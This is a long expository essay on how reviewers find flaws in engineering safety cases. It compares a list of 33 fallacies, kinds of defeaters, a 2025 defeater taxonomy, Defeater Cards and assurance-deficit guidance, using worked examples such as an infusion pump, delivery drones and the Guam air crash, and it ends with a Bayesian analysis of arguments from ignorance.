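Suppose an engineer tests 12 relays from one production batch, finds that one fails, and reports a failure probability of 8.333%. This is pseudo-precision, because even the first digit is doubtful. With one failure in 12, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 38%. The sample is also too small, and it may be unrepresentative because every relay came from the same batch. If the engineer added that the next relay is unlikely to fail because one just did, that would be the gambler's fallacy. "Faith in probability" presumably means treating an unlikely event as one that will not happen.

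### Unsupported assertions

To argue from ignorance is to support a claim by citing the lack of evidence against it. In Greenwell and colleagues' example, an author states that the list of credible hazards is complete because no evidence exists that any other hazard threatens safe operation, but mentions no attempt to find such evidence. The bus company in the earlier example would have made this mistake if it had held no hazard workshop and relied only on the absence of complaints about its gate.

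The entry exempts authors who cite a sufficiently thorough search that found nothing. The exemption matters because one of the team's reviewers at first applied the label to a passage in the Swiss repository case that both reviewers later judged sound.

An unjustified comparison treats two things as alike without showing that they are alike in the way that matters. Yuan and colleagues describe engineers who use the argument for a previous system to support a new one without stating the differences. Yuan and colleagues suggest this mistake may have contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which led to a number too large for the software to store. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

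Yuan and colleagues write the comparison in symbols, roughly as

$$\text{Alike}(x,y) \wedge \text{Safe}(y) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(x),$$

where $y$ is the old system and $x$ the new one. They repair it by adding a premise that the differences between $x$ and $y$ are minor. The repair is only as good as the support for that premise. A faster climb is no problem for most of a rocket's software, so the author has to show that each difference is minor for the particular part they want to reuse.

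An unjustified distinction is the opposite mistake. After a fire on another operator's aircraft, an airline might write that its own fleet is unaffected because it has different engines, without showing that the engines had anything to do with the fire.

Although the category covers claims stated without evidence, none of its three entries is for a claim that simply lacks evidence. The team found one such claim in the Swiss case, that Nagra's approach was conservative, and recorded it as an omission of key evidence.

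### Generalising from limited cases

The category of anecdotal arguments covers those in which an author shows that a claim holds in some circumstances and then asserts that it holds in all of them. Suppose a railway tests new brakes on dry track in summer, finds that every train stops within the required distance, and concludes that its trains will always stop in time. The tests don't show whether the trains will stop in time in autumn, when wet leaves make the rails slippery.

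The tests support the claim that the trains stop in time in the conditions tested, but the railway claims this for every condition in which they will run. Another thousand runs on dry track would not help, because they would not test any new conditions. An insufficient sample is a different mistake, because more of the same data would fix it. The railway has to test on slippery track, or limit the claim to dry rails and run its trains more slowly in autumn.

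"Destroying the exception" means applying a general rule to a case that it does not fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this mistake as "Accident." Engineers often rely on the rule that switching a machine off makes it safe. This works for a circular saw, but switching off a hospital ventilator can kill the patient. "Destroying the rule" is roughly the reverse mistake of basing a rule on one unusual case, such as concluding that seat belts are useless because one driver survived a crash by being thrown clear.

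An author who infers causation from correlation also relies on limited cases. For example, a depot's accidents might fall in the year it painted yellow lines on the floor, but if it also halved the night shift that year, the lines may have had no effect.

The remaining two entries, false dichotomy and damning the alternatives, fit the category less well. An author might argue that a plant must use either a manual valve or a new electronic controller, and that the manual valve is dangerous, so the controller is acceptable. This is a false dichotomy if there is another option, such as a mechanical cut-off. It also damns the alternatives, because the manual valve's faults are no evidence that the controller is safe. These fallacies may be grouped with anecdotes because the author has looked at only some of the options.

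### Omitted evidence and context

Omission of key evidence is both a category and an entry, because the team thought the fallacy has many special forms. Ul Muram and colleagues give an example of the general form, in which a team claims to have ruled out certain design faults by model checking, where software explores the possible states of a model of the design. The argument gives no evidence that the staff were trained in such methods, and untrained staff may overlook faults. Ul Muram and colleagues would accept the omission if the author gave a valid reason for it.

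Fallacious composition, which also came up in the whole-airspace study, is arguing that a whole is safe because its parts are. Graydon notes that this is a mistake only where the parts can interact to affect the property in question. If no panel in a train carriage contains asbestos, the panels together contain none. But if every panel passes a fire test, the carriage may still burn, because gaps between the panels can let air reach a fire. Fallacious division is the reverse, arguing that the parts are safe because the whole is. For example, a machine may be safe with its guard on, but its blade is not safe when a technician takes the guard off.

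*Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) quotes Howard Kahane's 1973 textbook *Logic and Philosophy*, which described non-trivial real-life examples of the fallacies of composition and division as unusual. They are probably more common in engineering, where people routinely divide a system into parts and assess each part separately.

Oversimplification means citing results from a model without showing that the model matches the real system. For example, an author might rely on a simulated evacuation in which every passenger walks at the same speed. Ignoring available counter-evidence means making a claim without addressing known evidence against it.

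#### The warning system at Guam

Two members of the team had met this sort of omission in an accident. Greenwell and Knight, in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, analyse the crash of Korean Air flight 801, which flew into a hill while approaching Guam in August 1997. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The airport had a system that warned air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low, and it covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. It had produced so many nuisance alarms that officials set it to ignore every aircraft within 54 nautical miles. Only a thin outer ring remained, with

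$$\frac{55^2 - 54^2}{55^2} \approx 3.6\%$$

of the original area. Investigators later simulated the approach without this restriction and found that the system would have given a warning 64 seconds before impact, which was enough time for the crew to act.

Anyone who cited the system as protection against such accidents would have been right that the airport had one, but would have left out the setting that made it useless near the runway. Evidence of the problem was available. In July 1995 a Federal Aviation Administration inspector recorded the restriction as an "informational" item and recommended no action. Another inspection in May 1997 missed it.

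Greenwell and Knight also discuss how the protections worked together. Besides the ground system, the crew normally had a radio beam to guide their descent, an on-board altitude warning system and their own approach procedures. An accident required all four to fail. If each independently fails one time in 100, the chance of that is $0.01^4$, or one in 100 million. At Guam, however, the radio beam was out of service and the ground system was ignoring the aircraft, which raises the chance in this example to $0.01^2$, or one in 10,000.

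Even this figure is right only if the other two protections were independent. The crew largely ignored the altitude calls from their onboard system, possibly because such systems were known to give nuisance messages over Guam. False alarms had led officials to disable one protection and may have led the crew to disregard another, a link that an argument treating each protection separately would have missed.

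### Misleading language

Yuan and colleagues illustrate ambiguous language with an author who uses "safety", "reliability" and "dependability" interchangeably. A lift door that always closes exactly as specified, but hard enough to break an arm, is reliable but unsafe. The mistake in the earlier argument about "tested" factory gates is equivocation.

Vague words such as "adequate" have no clear boundary. Suppressed quantification leaves out words such as "all" or "most", so "Operators notice the warning light" could mean all operators or most of them. A vacuous explanation repeats what it is supposed to explain, as in "The valve is fail-safe because it fails safely."

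### Why the authors sorted by type of argument

Greenwell and colleagues first sorted the fallacies by Damer's categories of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. A relevance fallacy uses premises that have no bearing on the claim, an acceptability fallacy uses an inherently faulty inference, and a sufficiency fallacy provides too little evidence. The team found that these categories did not match anything a reviewer would recognise in a safety case. A reviewer would already have to know what was wrong with an argument to classify the flaw as one of relevance, and the list was supposed to help reviewers find what was wrong.

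Many fallacies also fitted more than one category. Damer classed the fallacy of composition among the relevance or acceptability fallacies, but an author can often fix it by adding evidence, which makes it look like a problem of sufficiency. The category affects the repair, because a reviewer will tell the author to delete a premise that seems irrelevant but to add more support if the existing support seems insufficient.

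The team therefore grouped the fallacies by the type of argument in which they occur. A reviewer who sees failure statistics can turn to the five mathematical fallacies and ignore the other 28 entries. This grouping works well for statistics and appeals to standards, which are easy to recognise, but less well for omitted evidence, which does not appear on the page. "Circular reasoning" and "unsupported assertions" are also faults rather than types of argument, so the reviewer again has to know what is wrong before choosing the category.

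In later work, Yuan and colleagues and Ul Muram and colleagues both still describe the list as having the three older groups of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency.

### Reviewing a flawed argument

Greenwell and colleagues suggest an order in which a reviewer might apply the categories. Here is an invented argument for an infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug into a patient's vein:

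> (1) The pump's alarm detects every serious fault, since a fault is serious only if it sets off the alarm. (2) The manufacturer has won two design awards, and the pump meets the electrical standard for household appliances. (3) A pump ran on water for 500 hours without a dosing error, so errors will occur less than once in 10,000 hours. (4) Nobody has told the manufacturer of a hazard missing from its log, so the log is complete. (5) One hospital ward used the pump for a month without trouble, so patients can use it at home. (6) The motor, the battery and the alarm each passed their tests, so the alarm will sound whenever the pump stops. (7) Nurses respond promptly to alarms, so no patient will come to harm.

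The reviewer first checks the structure for circularity. Sentence 1 defines "serious" circularly. By that definition, even an alarm that never sounded would detect every "serious" fault. The manufacturer should define a serious fault by its effect on the patient, such as a dose error of more than 10%, and then test whether the alarm detects each fault that could cause such an effect.

The next fallacies to check for are irrelevant premises and improper appeals to authority. The design awards in sentence 2 are an irrelevant premise, so the manufacturer can delete them. The household standard is an improper authority because it was not written for machines connected to a patient's bloodstream. The manufacturer needs to show that the pump meets the standard for medical electrical equipment.

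The reviewer then checks the statistics. In sentence 3, a pump that made an error every 1,000 hours on average, ten times as often as the manufacturer claims, would still have about a 61% chance of passing the test ($e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$). To support the claim with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs a test of $t$ hours without an error, where

$$e^{-t/10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad t \approx 30{,}000.$$

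A hundred pumps could do this in 300 hours each. They should also pump the thicker drugs that hospitals use, because water alone is an unrepresentative sample.

Unsupported and anecdotal claims come next. Sentence 4 is an argument from ignorance. To fix it, the manufacturer should describe who searched for hazards, how, and for how long. Sentence 5 generalises from a ward to a home, where the patient may have no one to help if the tube becomes blocked. The manufacturer could run a trial in homes or restrict the pump to hospitals.

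When an argument follows an accepted pattern, the team advises reviewers to check that it includes every part of the pattern. Sentence 6 follows the common pattern of arguing over components but omits their interactions, so it is a fallacious composition. If the alarm and the motor share the battery, a flat battery will both stop the pump and silence the alarm. The manufacturer could give the alarm its own battery and test the assembled pump with the main battery flat.

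The last problems are in the language of sentence 7, which leaves out how many nurses respond and uses the vague word "promptly". The manufacturer could repair it by stating that a nurse arrived within two minutes of 95% of alarms and giving evidence that patients can tolerate the delay. It would also have to weaken the conclusion, because a figure of 95% does not support the words "no patient".

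A reviewer who took each sentence separately could still miss the omission, because noticing it requires reading sentences 5 and 7 together. In sentence 5, the pump is used at home, but sentence 7 relies on nurses.

Several of these flaws also fit more than one label. Sentence 4 also omits key evidence, and the ward in sentence 5 is also an unrepresentative sample. The team thought such overlap was unlikely to cause trouble. Here it is common but mostly harmless, because the repair is the same under either label. The reviewer does have to give a reason for alleging a fallacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the allegation, and notes that a label can seem to apply to reasoning that turns out to be sound.

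### What the list leaves out

The team's list omits two kinds of flaw that account for seven of the 45 the team had found in real safety cases. Four of these seven were hasty inductive generalisations, in which an author offers too little evidence for a claim. The team excluded this fallacy because its definition is so broad that it covers most of the others.

That isn't a good reason, because the narrower entries don't cover everything. The railway that tested its brakes only on dry track has made a hasty generalisation, but no entry under anecdotal arguments plainly describes its mistake. A reviewer would have to rely on the category's definition or stretch "unrepresentative sample" to fit. The team were also inconsistent, because they kept omission of key evidence, which is just as broad, as both a category and an entry. They could have done the same with hasty generalisation.

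The other three flaws were cases of drawing the wrong conclusion, where the evidence supports a claim other than the one made. Greenwell and colleagues removed this fallacy along with others they considered unlikely to appear in safety arguments, although they had just found it in one. They give no separate reason for excluding it.

Whether a reviewer reports an irrelevant premise or a wrong conclusion can affect the repair, even though both labels arguably describe the same mismatch. Graydon gives the example of someone who concludes that software will meet its deadlines because engineers have reviewed the code and it has passed unit tests, which check small pieces in isolation. A reviewer who called these premises irrelevant might tell the author to delete them. But they are good evidence that the pieces compute the right results, so the author should keep them for that claim and measure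 the timing separately.

The list also has no entry called "using the wrong reasons", the most frequent flaw in the real cases. The nearest entry is "irrelevant premise", which the team filed under diversionary arguments. But Eurocontrol's premises about the specification of flight-crew training made up most of the support for its claim rather than distracting from that support, so a reviewer who looked only for padding could easily overlook them.

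Excluding wishful thinking is easier to defend. The team reasoned that nobody is likely to write in a safety case that a system is safe because they want it to be. Wishful thinking usually affects what people look for and how they judge it, as when those responsible for the Nimrod assumed that it was "safe anyway". A reviewer can find the results, such as missing evidence, but can rarely tell from the text that wishful thinking caused them.

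The team removed some fallacies because it simply assumed that deception does not occur. For many of these, the assumption does little harm. Threats and personal attacks are rare in engineering documents, and "ignoring available counter-evidence" covers an author who hides a failed test, whether or not the author meant to deceive. However, people can commit some of the removed fallacies honestly. An author who misunderstands an objection and answers a weaker one has produced a straw man without any bad intent, and the list has no entry for it. A reviewer who assumes honesty also has less reason to check the evidence itself, and the Nimrod handover shows how misleading an author's account can be.

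The reason for excluding formal fallacies is also weak, since a computer could check a deductive argument without anyone having run the check. The earlier argument that the gate reversed, so the pressure strip must work, is a formal fallacy that the team excluded. But the evidence from the three cases supports their decision, because Graydon observes that none of the seven kinds of flaw they found was strictly formal.

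Of the smaller exclusions, leaving out the regression fallacy looks like a mistake. Accidents tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway. A factory that fits new guards after such a year will probably have fewer accidents even if the guards are useless, and may cite the drop in a safety case. The nearest remaining entry, "correlation implies causation", does not prompt a reviewer to ask whether the year before was unusual.

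The team designed the list so that others could add to it, which would fix most of these gaps. One member, Michael Holloway, later took another approach with Wasson in *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (2021). In their method, the reviewer asks four questions about each step: whether its form is proper, whether the premises are believable and relevant, whether the reasoning is acceptable, and whether the reviewer is justified in accepting the conclusion with the confidence required. A reviewer using these questions would catch a wrong conclusion or a hasty generalisation without having to name it. The questions give less help with what to look for, since none of them mentions specific problems such as two alarms sharing a battery. Holloway and Wasson claimed only that the method was ready for a trial, not that anyone had used it on a real project.

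## What do later lists of weaknesses add?

A reviewer can use the list of 33 fallacies to explain why a step in an argument is weak. But a safety case can also fail because a claim is false or a test result is wrong, and these are not mistakes in reasoning. Most later authors instead collect defeaters, which cover both mistakes in reasoning and factual errors.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) also want reviewers to write defeaters down. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* argues that sceptical debate is the best defence against confirmation bias, and that a record of the debate saves later reviewers from repeating it. In their method, a reviewer can attach even a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here", to any part of the diagram, and somebody then has to investigate it. If the doubt is justified, the argument's authors must change the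 argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the problem as a small remaining risk. If the doubt is mistaken, they add an argument that refutes it. Until the doubt is resolved, the software treats the doubted part, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported.

Their example is an electrician who argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, switch and wiring are fine. A reviewer objects that each could work now but fail soon. The electrician can answer part of this objection by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but the switch and wiring might still wear out, so the top claim stays unsupported until the argument also covers the future. With the label "omission of key evidence", the reviewer would have identified the same gap, but not which parts of it the electrician had since closed.

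### Three kinds of defeater

*Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Shahandashti, 2024) explains the usual three kinds of defeater with another example about a light. The claim is that the light turns on. Part of the support is that someone shook the bulb and heard no rattle, combined with the rule that a bulb that doesn't rattle isn't defective.

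- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, the power may be off.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The person who shook the bulb may be hard of hearing.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might be false even if the evidence is good. The bulb may be an LED, which can be broken without rattling.

The safety argument for the bus company's gate had all three kinds of weakness. The gate rolls away in a power cut, which rebuts the claim that every hazard is under control. The 20 trials typed as 200 undermine the test report, and the steel post undercuts the step from the trials to the safety of pedestrians. A fallacy is a fault in a step of an argument, so lists of fallacies mostly help with undercutting.

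Authors don't fully agree on the division. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, describes undermining as rebuttal aimed at the evidence. Others split undercutting further, according to whether the rule is invalid, misused or irrelevant to the case.

### Defeaters in published safety arguments

A reviewer who knows the three kinds still has little guidance on where to look. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to help by sorting defeaters that others had already found. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for papers from 2004 to 2024, using terms such as "safety cases", "fallacies" and "doubts", and followed citations to find more. Many of the papers contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. They ended up with six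 safety arguments from ten papers, including arguments their own team had written for small drones.

Two of the authors analysed these independently and gave each new defeater a code, a short label for the type of problem. They then revised the codes until they agreed, merged those that overlapped, and arrived at seven categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning is faulty | The drone's battery is new, so the flight will succeed |
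| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those assumed | A stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests are unreliable or incomplete | The tests behind the wind limit left out turbulence |
| Requirements | A safety requirement is missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent | The diagnostics do not cover the communications system |
| Structural | The design has a built-in weakness | The transmitter has no backup |
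| Adversarial | Somebody interferes on purpose | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Chance or ignorance affects the outcome | Spurious sensor data hide an obstacle |

Only the first category is about reasoning. Gohar and colleagues adopted 18 fallacies for it, mostly using names from Greenwell's team. These include hasty generalisation, drawing the wrong conclusion and using the wrong reasons, which are missing from the list of 33. The 2025 taxonomy therefore has a label for each of the 45 flaws in the 2006 study's three safety cases.

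The other six categories are about the system and the evidence, and many of their examples, such as strong wind causing a drone to crash, would also come up in an ordinary hazard analysis. Gohar and colleagues say that defeaters are different because they target the argument, but "the battery becomes physically detached during flight" targets the argument only by naming a hazard it doesn't cover. This overlap isn't necessarily bad, as Bloomfield and colleagues liken the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and expect some defeaters to reveal new hazards.

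Some of the taxonomy's examples are poor. Its example of the gambler's fallacy is someone concluding that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. Someone committing that fallacy would think a crash was "due". The flights, like the 200 trials of the gate, are evidence though not proof, and a reviewer who followed the example might reject a useful record.

The categories also overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge. Gusty or unexpectedly strong wind appears in their examples of logical, contextual, evidence and uncertainty defeaters. The repetition may help reviewers find problems, since it gives them several chances to think of wind. But two reviewers could easily put the same defeater in different categories, so counts by category would mean little.

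Six arguments is also a very small sample. If a type of defeater occurred in one safety case in ten, six randomly chosen cases would all lack it about 53% of the time ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$). Researchers would need 29 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These six were not chosen randomly, because they had to be public and already contain defeaters. Gohar and colleagues warn that their categories may reinforce known patterns and make reviewers less inventive about new ones.

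### What a Defeater Card records

A category doesn't tell the next reader how serious a defeater is or what anyone did about it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a form for this. They complain that several published defeaters are too vague to be useful and amount to "Unless it doesn't work". From 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation, they derived 16 criteria for a good record and turned them into six questions:

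- What does the defeater challenge, and how did it come to light?
- Why does it matter, what does it assume, and how severe is it?
- Who found it, and with what expertise or software?
- When does it arise, and how often?
- Where in the system, and under what operating conditions?
- How will the team fix or monitor it, how well does the fix work, and what risk remains?

Each card also has a version number, a date, a type and a status, such as "open" or "mitigated".

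One of the two case studies is about a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. According to the safety case, the drone reliably detects all nearby airborne hazards by combining radar, a camera and position broadcasts from other aircraft. In tests, these sources sometimes gave conflicting readings, and the drone switched back and forth between avoiding and ignoring an object. It took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The card identifies the original argument's assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. If the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their shared errors. The proposed fix is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

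Because the card has the fix and the causes on one page, a reader can see that they don't match very well. Moving the camera addresses glare, but not the other causes, which include radar clutter and poor calibration. The delays are also described as longer than 1.5 seconds and the limit as 2 seconds, with no explanation of how the flights exceeded the limit.

The second case study is about a circuit made of DNA, a technology that could have uses in drug delivery. The claim was that the circuit reliably registers the order in which its inputs arrive. In the laboratory its timing drifted, and it did so consistently when the "toeholds", the short stretches where one strand attaches to another, were six or seven units long. According to the card, this happened because the tolerances came from idealised conditions, which the original argument had not mentioned. The fix was to standardise the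 concentrations and use toeholds of five to seven units, after which the signals came within 5% of the predicted time. But that range still includes six and seven units, so standardising the concentrations may have made most of the difference. The authors classed this defeater as "logical", although tolerances that hold only in ideal conditions would fit better under evidence validity in their taxonomy.

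The case studies show that the form can work for very different systems and can expose hidden assumptions. They are weak evidence that the cards improve reviews, because the inventors of the form chose the examples and did not compare the cards with any other method. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people writing a safety case fill in cards for trivial doubts and leave out serious ones to make the case look robust.

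*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues against this whole line of work, on the grounds that existing notations already provide everything engineers need and that engineers should apply them better. A safety case that plays no active part in development will probably become "shelf-ware" and suffer from confirmation bias. Cards would not help much in such a project, since a team that writes its safety case after development can write its cards then too.

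### Gaps in knowledge and biased authors

A defeater is a specific objection, whereas an assurance deficit is a gap where nobody has looked for evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes deficits as possible "blind spots", where new evidence might support the claim or refute it. For example, an argument might claim that a program always returns a value, though nobody has analysed the program for infinite loops. The reviewer should ask how likely it is that such an analysis would find one. A list of deficits narrows an otherwise endless search for counter-evidence.

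Researchers at York University in Toronto have tried to combine deficits and fallacies in one scheme. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners*, call both "assurance weakeners". Shahandashti's thesis sorts the weakeners in 39 studies into four kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, epistemic uncertainty from incomplete knowledge, and ontological uncertainty from complete ignorance of something important. The fourth kind, argument uncertainty, covers flawed reasoning.

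Shahandashti puts all three kinds of defeater under argument uncertainty and treats them as equivalent to logical fallacies, which isn't quite right, because a mistyped test report undermines an argument without any fault in the reasoning. The vocabulary is also less uniform than was intended in the thesis. Shahandashti calls epistemic uncertainties "unknown unknowns", whereas Gohar and colleagues call them "known unknowns" and use "unknown unknowns" for ontological uncertainties.

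The survey is more useful for showing what researchers have studied. Shahandashti lists 26 studies on reducing or removing weakeners and 14 on representing them in diagrams, but only five on detecting them (a few studies appear in more than one group). *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) calls for notations such as GSN to build on a combined taxonomy, because they may currently miss some kinds of weakness. Somebody still has to notice a weakness before a notation can display it.

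The guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club is more practical. Authors, reviewers and assessors from industry and universities agreed it by consensus. They name four common weaknesses and suggest a response to each:

- For evidence that is untrustworthy, or facts that weaken the argument, analyse the evidence systematically.
- For logical fallacies, stand back and look at the whole argument, then examine how individual claims connect.
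- For premises that are too weak for the conclusion, question the context of the argument as well as the evidence.
- For confirmation bias, challenge both the argument and the evidence.

The advice to examine how claims connect is sensible but broad. Reviewers still need to know what a bad connection looks like, and the list of 33 fallacies is much more useful for that.

The guidance adds more on bias, including wishful thinking, which Greenwell's team had left out. Besides confirmation bias, it covers scrutinising unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, misreading data to get an expected result, ignoring obvious bad news, and rejecting new evidence because it conflicts with old beliefs. A reviewer can seldom diagnose these from a document, so the working group's advice is mostly about how people work. The group recommends that colleagues ask "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am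 I right?", and that a safety case describe both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) similarly proposes a "countercase", a complete argument that the top claim is false.

For an assurance deficit, the working group offers four remedies: change the system's design, change how people operate it, change the argument (for example, by adding an independent source of evidence), or gather more evidence that the existing support is sound. The group illustrates deficits with an imaginary insulin pump whose users might modify it, so that it no longer matches its design documents. In the example, this worry is dismissed partly because nobody has reported such modifications. Unless somebody has looked for them, this reasoning is the argument from ignorance on the list of 33. The example also relies on the pump's built-in checks, which would probably detect tampering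 and are much better support than the lack of reports.

### Where each list puts the same three flaws

Suppose that a delivery company's safety case for a drone contains these statements:

1. The parachute will open in time if the motors fail. (The company offers no evidence.)
2. The drone used little power in two one-minute flights, so its battery will last for an eight-minute delivery.
3. The drone is stable in winds of up to 12 metres per second. (The company tested it over an open field, and the safety case doesn't mention that it will fly between tall buildings.)

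The first is an unsupported assertion, the second an overgeneralisation, and the third omits the operating context. The authors of the lists did not classify these statements, but their definitions suggest the following places:

| List | Parachute | Battery | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 fallacies | Omission of key evidence | Insufficient or unrepresentative sample | Omission of key evidence |
| Three kinds of defeater | No clear place | Undercutting | Undercutting |
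| 2025 taxonomy | Logical: omission of key evidence | Logical: hasty generalisation | Contextual: environmental factors |
| Assurance weakeners | Epistemic uncertainty | Argument uncertainty | Epistemic or ontological uncertainty |
| Club guidance | Premises too weak | Logical fallacy | Premises too weak, because of context |

The parachute example doesn't fit well into the three kinds of defeater because it has no evidence to undermine and no step to undercut. A reviewer could look for a rebuttal, such as a parachute that tangles at low height, but shouldn't have to, since providing evidence is the company's job. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid the problem because their software flags any unsupported claim, unless the argument's writers have declared it an assumption and justified it.

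The lack of data on wind between buildings is the hardest flaw to notice, because a reviewer has to ask where the drone will fly. The 2025 taxonomy helps most here, because "environmental factors" directly prompts that question. "Omission of key evidence" could refer to any missing evidence. Under the York scheme, the right category depends on whether the company knew it lacked the data or had never thought about the wind, which a reviewer often can't tell from the document.

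The Club's guidance is the best of the five on what to do next. Its four remedies for the wind would be to fit stronger motors, fly only in light winds, add an independent source of evidence such as wind measurements along the route, or repeat the tests between tall buildings. Gohar and colleagues also suggest remedies for several of their categories, such as redundancy, maintenance and training for contextual defeaters, but these are more general. A Defeater Card has space for the chosen remedy and the remaining risk, but it offers little help in choosing. The Club's four remedies don't settle how much is enough either. The working group says that engineers could keep gathering evidence forever, and have to judge when a deficit is tolerable and justify that decision.

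### Has anyone tested the lists?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these lists is complete, or whether different users classify the same flaw in the same way.

Researchers could test whether a list is complete by having experts find the flaws in safety cases that were not used to make it, then counting the flaws that fit no entry. The closest test so far is the comparison with the 45 flaws from 2006, in which the list of 33 has no proper entry for at least seven. The 2025 taxonomy does better, but most of its fallacies came from the team that found those flaws, so this is hardly an independent test. Gohar and colleagues applied their taxonomy to a safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, but the case was their own and they did not report how many defeaters failed to fit. Completeness also matters for the Club's advice on when to stop looking for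 challenges. The Club suggests applying a full set of prompts to every part of the argument, which gives a clear end point only if the set is complete.

Testing agreement would be easier. Two reviewers could sort the same flaws separately, and researchers could correct the result for luck with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of flaws on which the reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each reviewer calls 70% of the flaws "logical" and 30% "contextual". They would agree on 58% by chance ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so an actual agreement of 70% would give a kappa of only about 0.29, which is poor. The two authors who coded the defeaters for the 2025 taxonomy worked independently at first, so they could have calculated such a figure, but they reported only that they reached consensus.

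## When is a suspicious inference not a fallacy?

In the 2006 study, one reviewer marked three flaws in the Swiss waste repository case and the other marked none. One of the three, "arguing from ignorance", was a false alarm, since both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound. Greenwell and colleagues do not identify the passage, but it may have been Nagra's statement that "no issues have been identified that have the potential to compromise safety". Nagra had studied the rock and modelled the repository in detail, so its failure to find a problem was some evidence that there was none, even though the statement resembles the textbook fallacy of concluding that no problem exists because nobody has found one.

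Some philosophers think critics should stop using fallacy labels because the labels also fit so much sound reasoning. Judging that objection is easier if we know when a suspicious inference is sound.

### When "we found no hazard" is evidence

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) analyses arguments from ignorance with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects appeared" is a good argument if a proper test would have revealed such effects. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" has a similar form, but it is weak because there is no good test for ghosts and because ghosts were already unlikely.

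The rule works equally well for a hazard search. Let $R$ mean that a serious hazard remains off the list, and $N$ that a search finds nothing new. Let $d$ be the chance that the search would find the hazard if it existed, and assume that the search never reports a hazard that isn't there. Then

$$P(R \mid N) = \frac{P(R)\,(1-d)}{P(R)\,(1-d) + 1 - P(R)}.$$

Suppose that before the search the engineers put the probability of a remaining hazard at 0.2. If the search would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result gives

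$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.02.$$

If the search would catch it only 10% of the time, the result is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.18.$$

A thorough team and a careless team could both truthfully write "we searched and found no further hazards" in their safety cases. The thorough team's search has cut the probability that a hazard remains unfound to about an eighth of what it was, while the careless team's has hardly changed it.

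A quicker way to calculate this is to multiply the odds by the share of hazards the search would miss. The thorough search turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 40. A second search of the same quality would make them 1 to 400, but only if the two searches were independent. Two workshops with the same staff and checklist will probably overlook the same things.

The starting probability matters too. If the machine were so new that the engineers put the chance of a remaining hazard at 0.8, a clean result from the thorough search would lower it only to about 0.29. Whether 0.02 is low enough depends on the harm. That probability may be tolerable for a hazard that could bruise someone, but not for one that could release radioactive material over a city.

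Nobody knows $d$ exactly, and it varies with the type of hazard. A workshop of bus drivers would probably think of a gate closing on a pedestrian, but might well miss a gate rolling away in a power cut unless one of them had once pushed it by hand. So the calculation mainly helps reviewers see that they should ask who searched, how, and whether that method has found this type of hazard before.

*The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) compares two real arguments of the same form. Sceptics doubt "recovered memories" of satanic cults that sacrificed babies, because nobody has found any trace of the murders. Creationists doubt evolution because of gaps in the fossil record. The sceptics have the better argument, since so many murders would almost certainly have left bodies or reports of missing infants. Fossils form so rarely that gaps are likely even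 if evolution is true.

The same issue arises when a written record doesn't mention something. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and hearing that he hasn't said he isn't coming. This means very little if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. Similarly, the lack of a hazard log entry about ice on the gate's rail is reassuring only if staff would have logged any ice.

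Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people notice such differences. They asked 72 students to rate arguments from 0 to 10. Arguments like the ghost one, which conclude that a claim is true because no source denies it, averaged 3.4. But the average was 6.2 when the source was a library catalogue that didn't list a book as off the shelf. In another experiment, with 73 students and staff, replacing an unreliable source with a reliable one raised the average rating from 3.2 to 5.6. So ordinary readers don't judge an argument by its type alone. However, none of these arguments came from a safety case, and the experimenters told readers where the evidence came from, which people who write safety cases don't always do.

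### Standards, experts and service history

The calculation depends on how likely the same evidence would be if the system were dangerous. Reviewers can apply the same test to several other inferences on the list of 33 fallacies.

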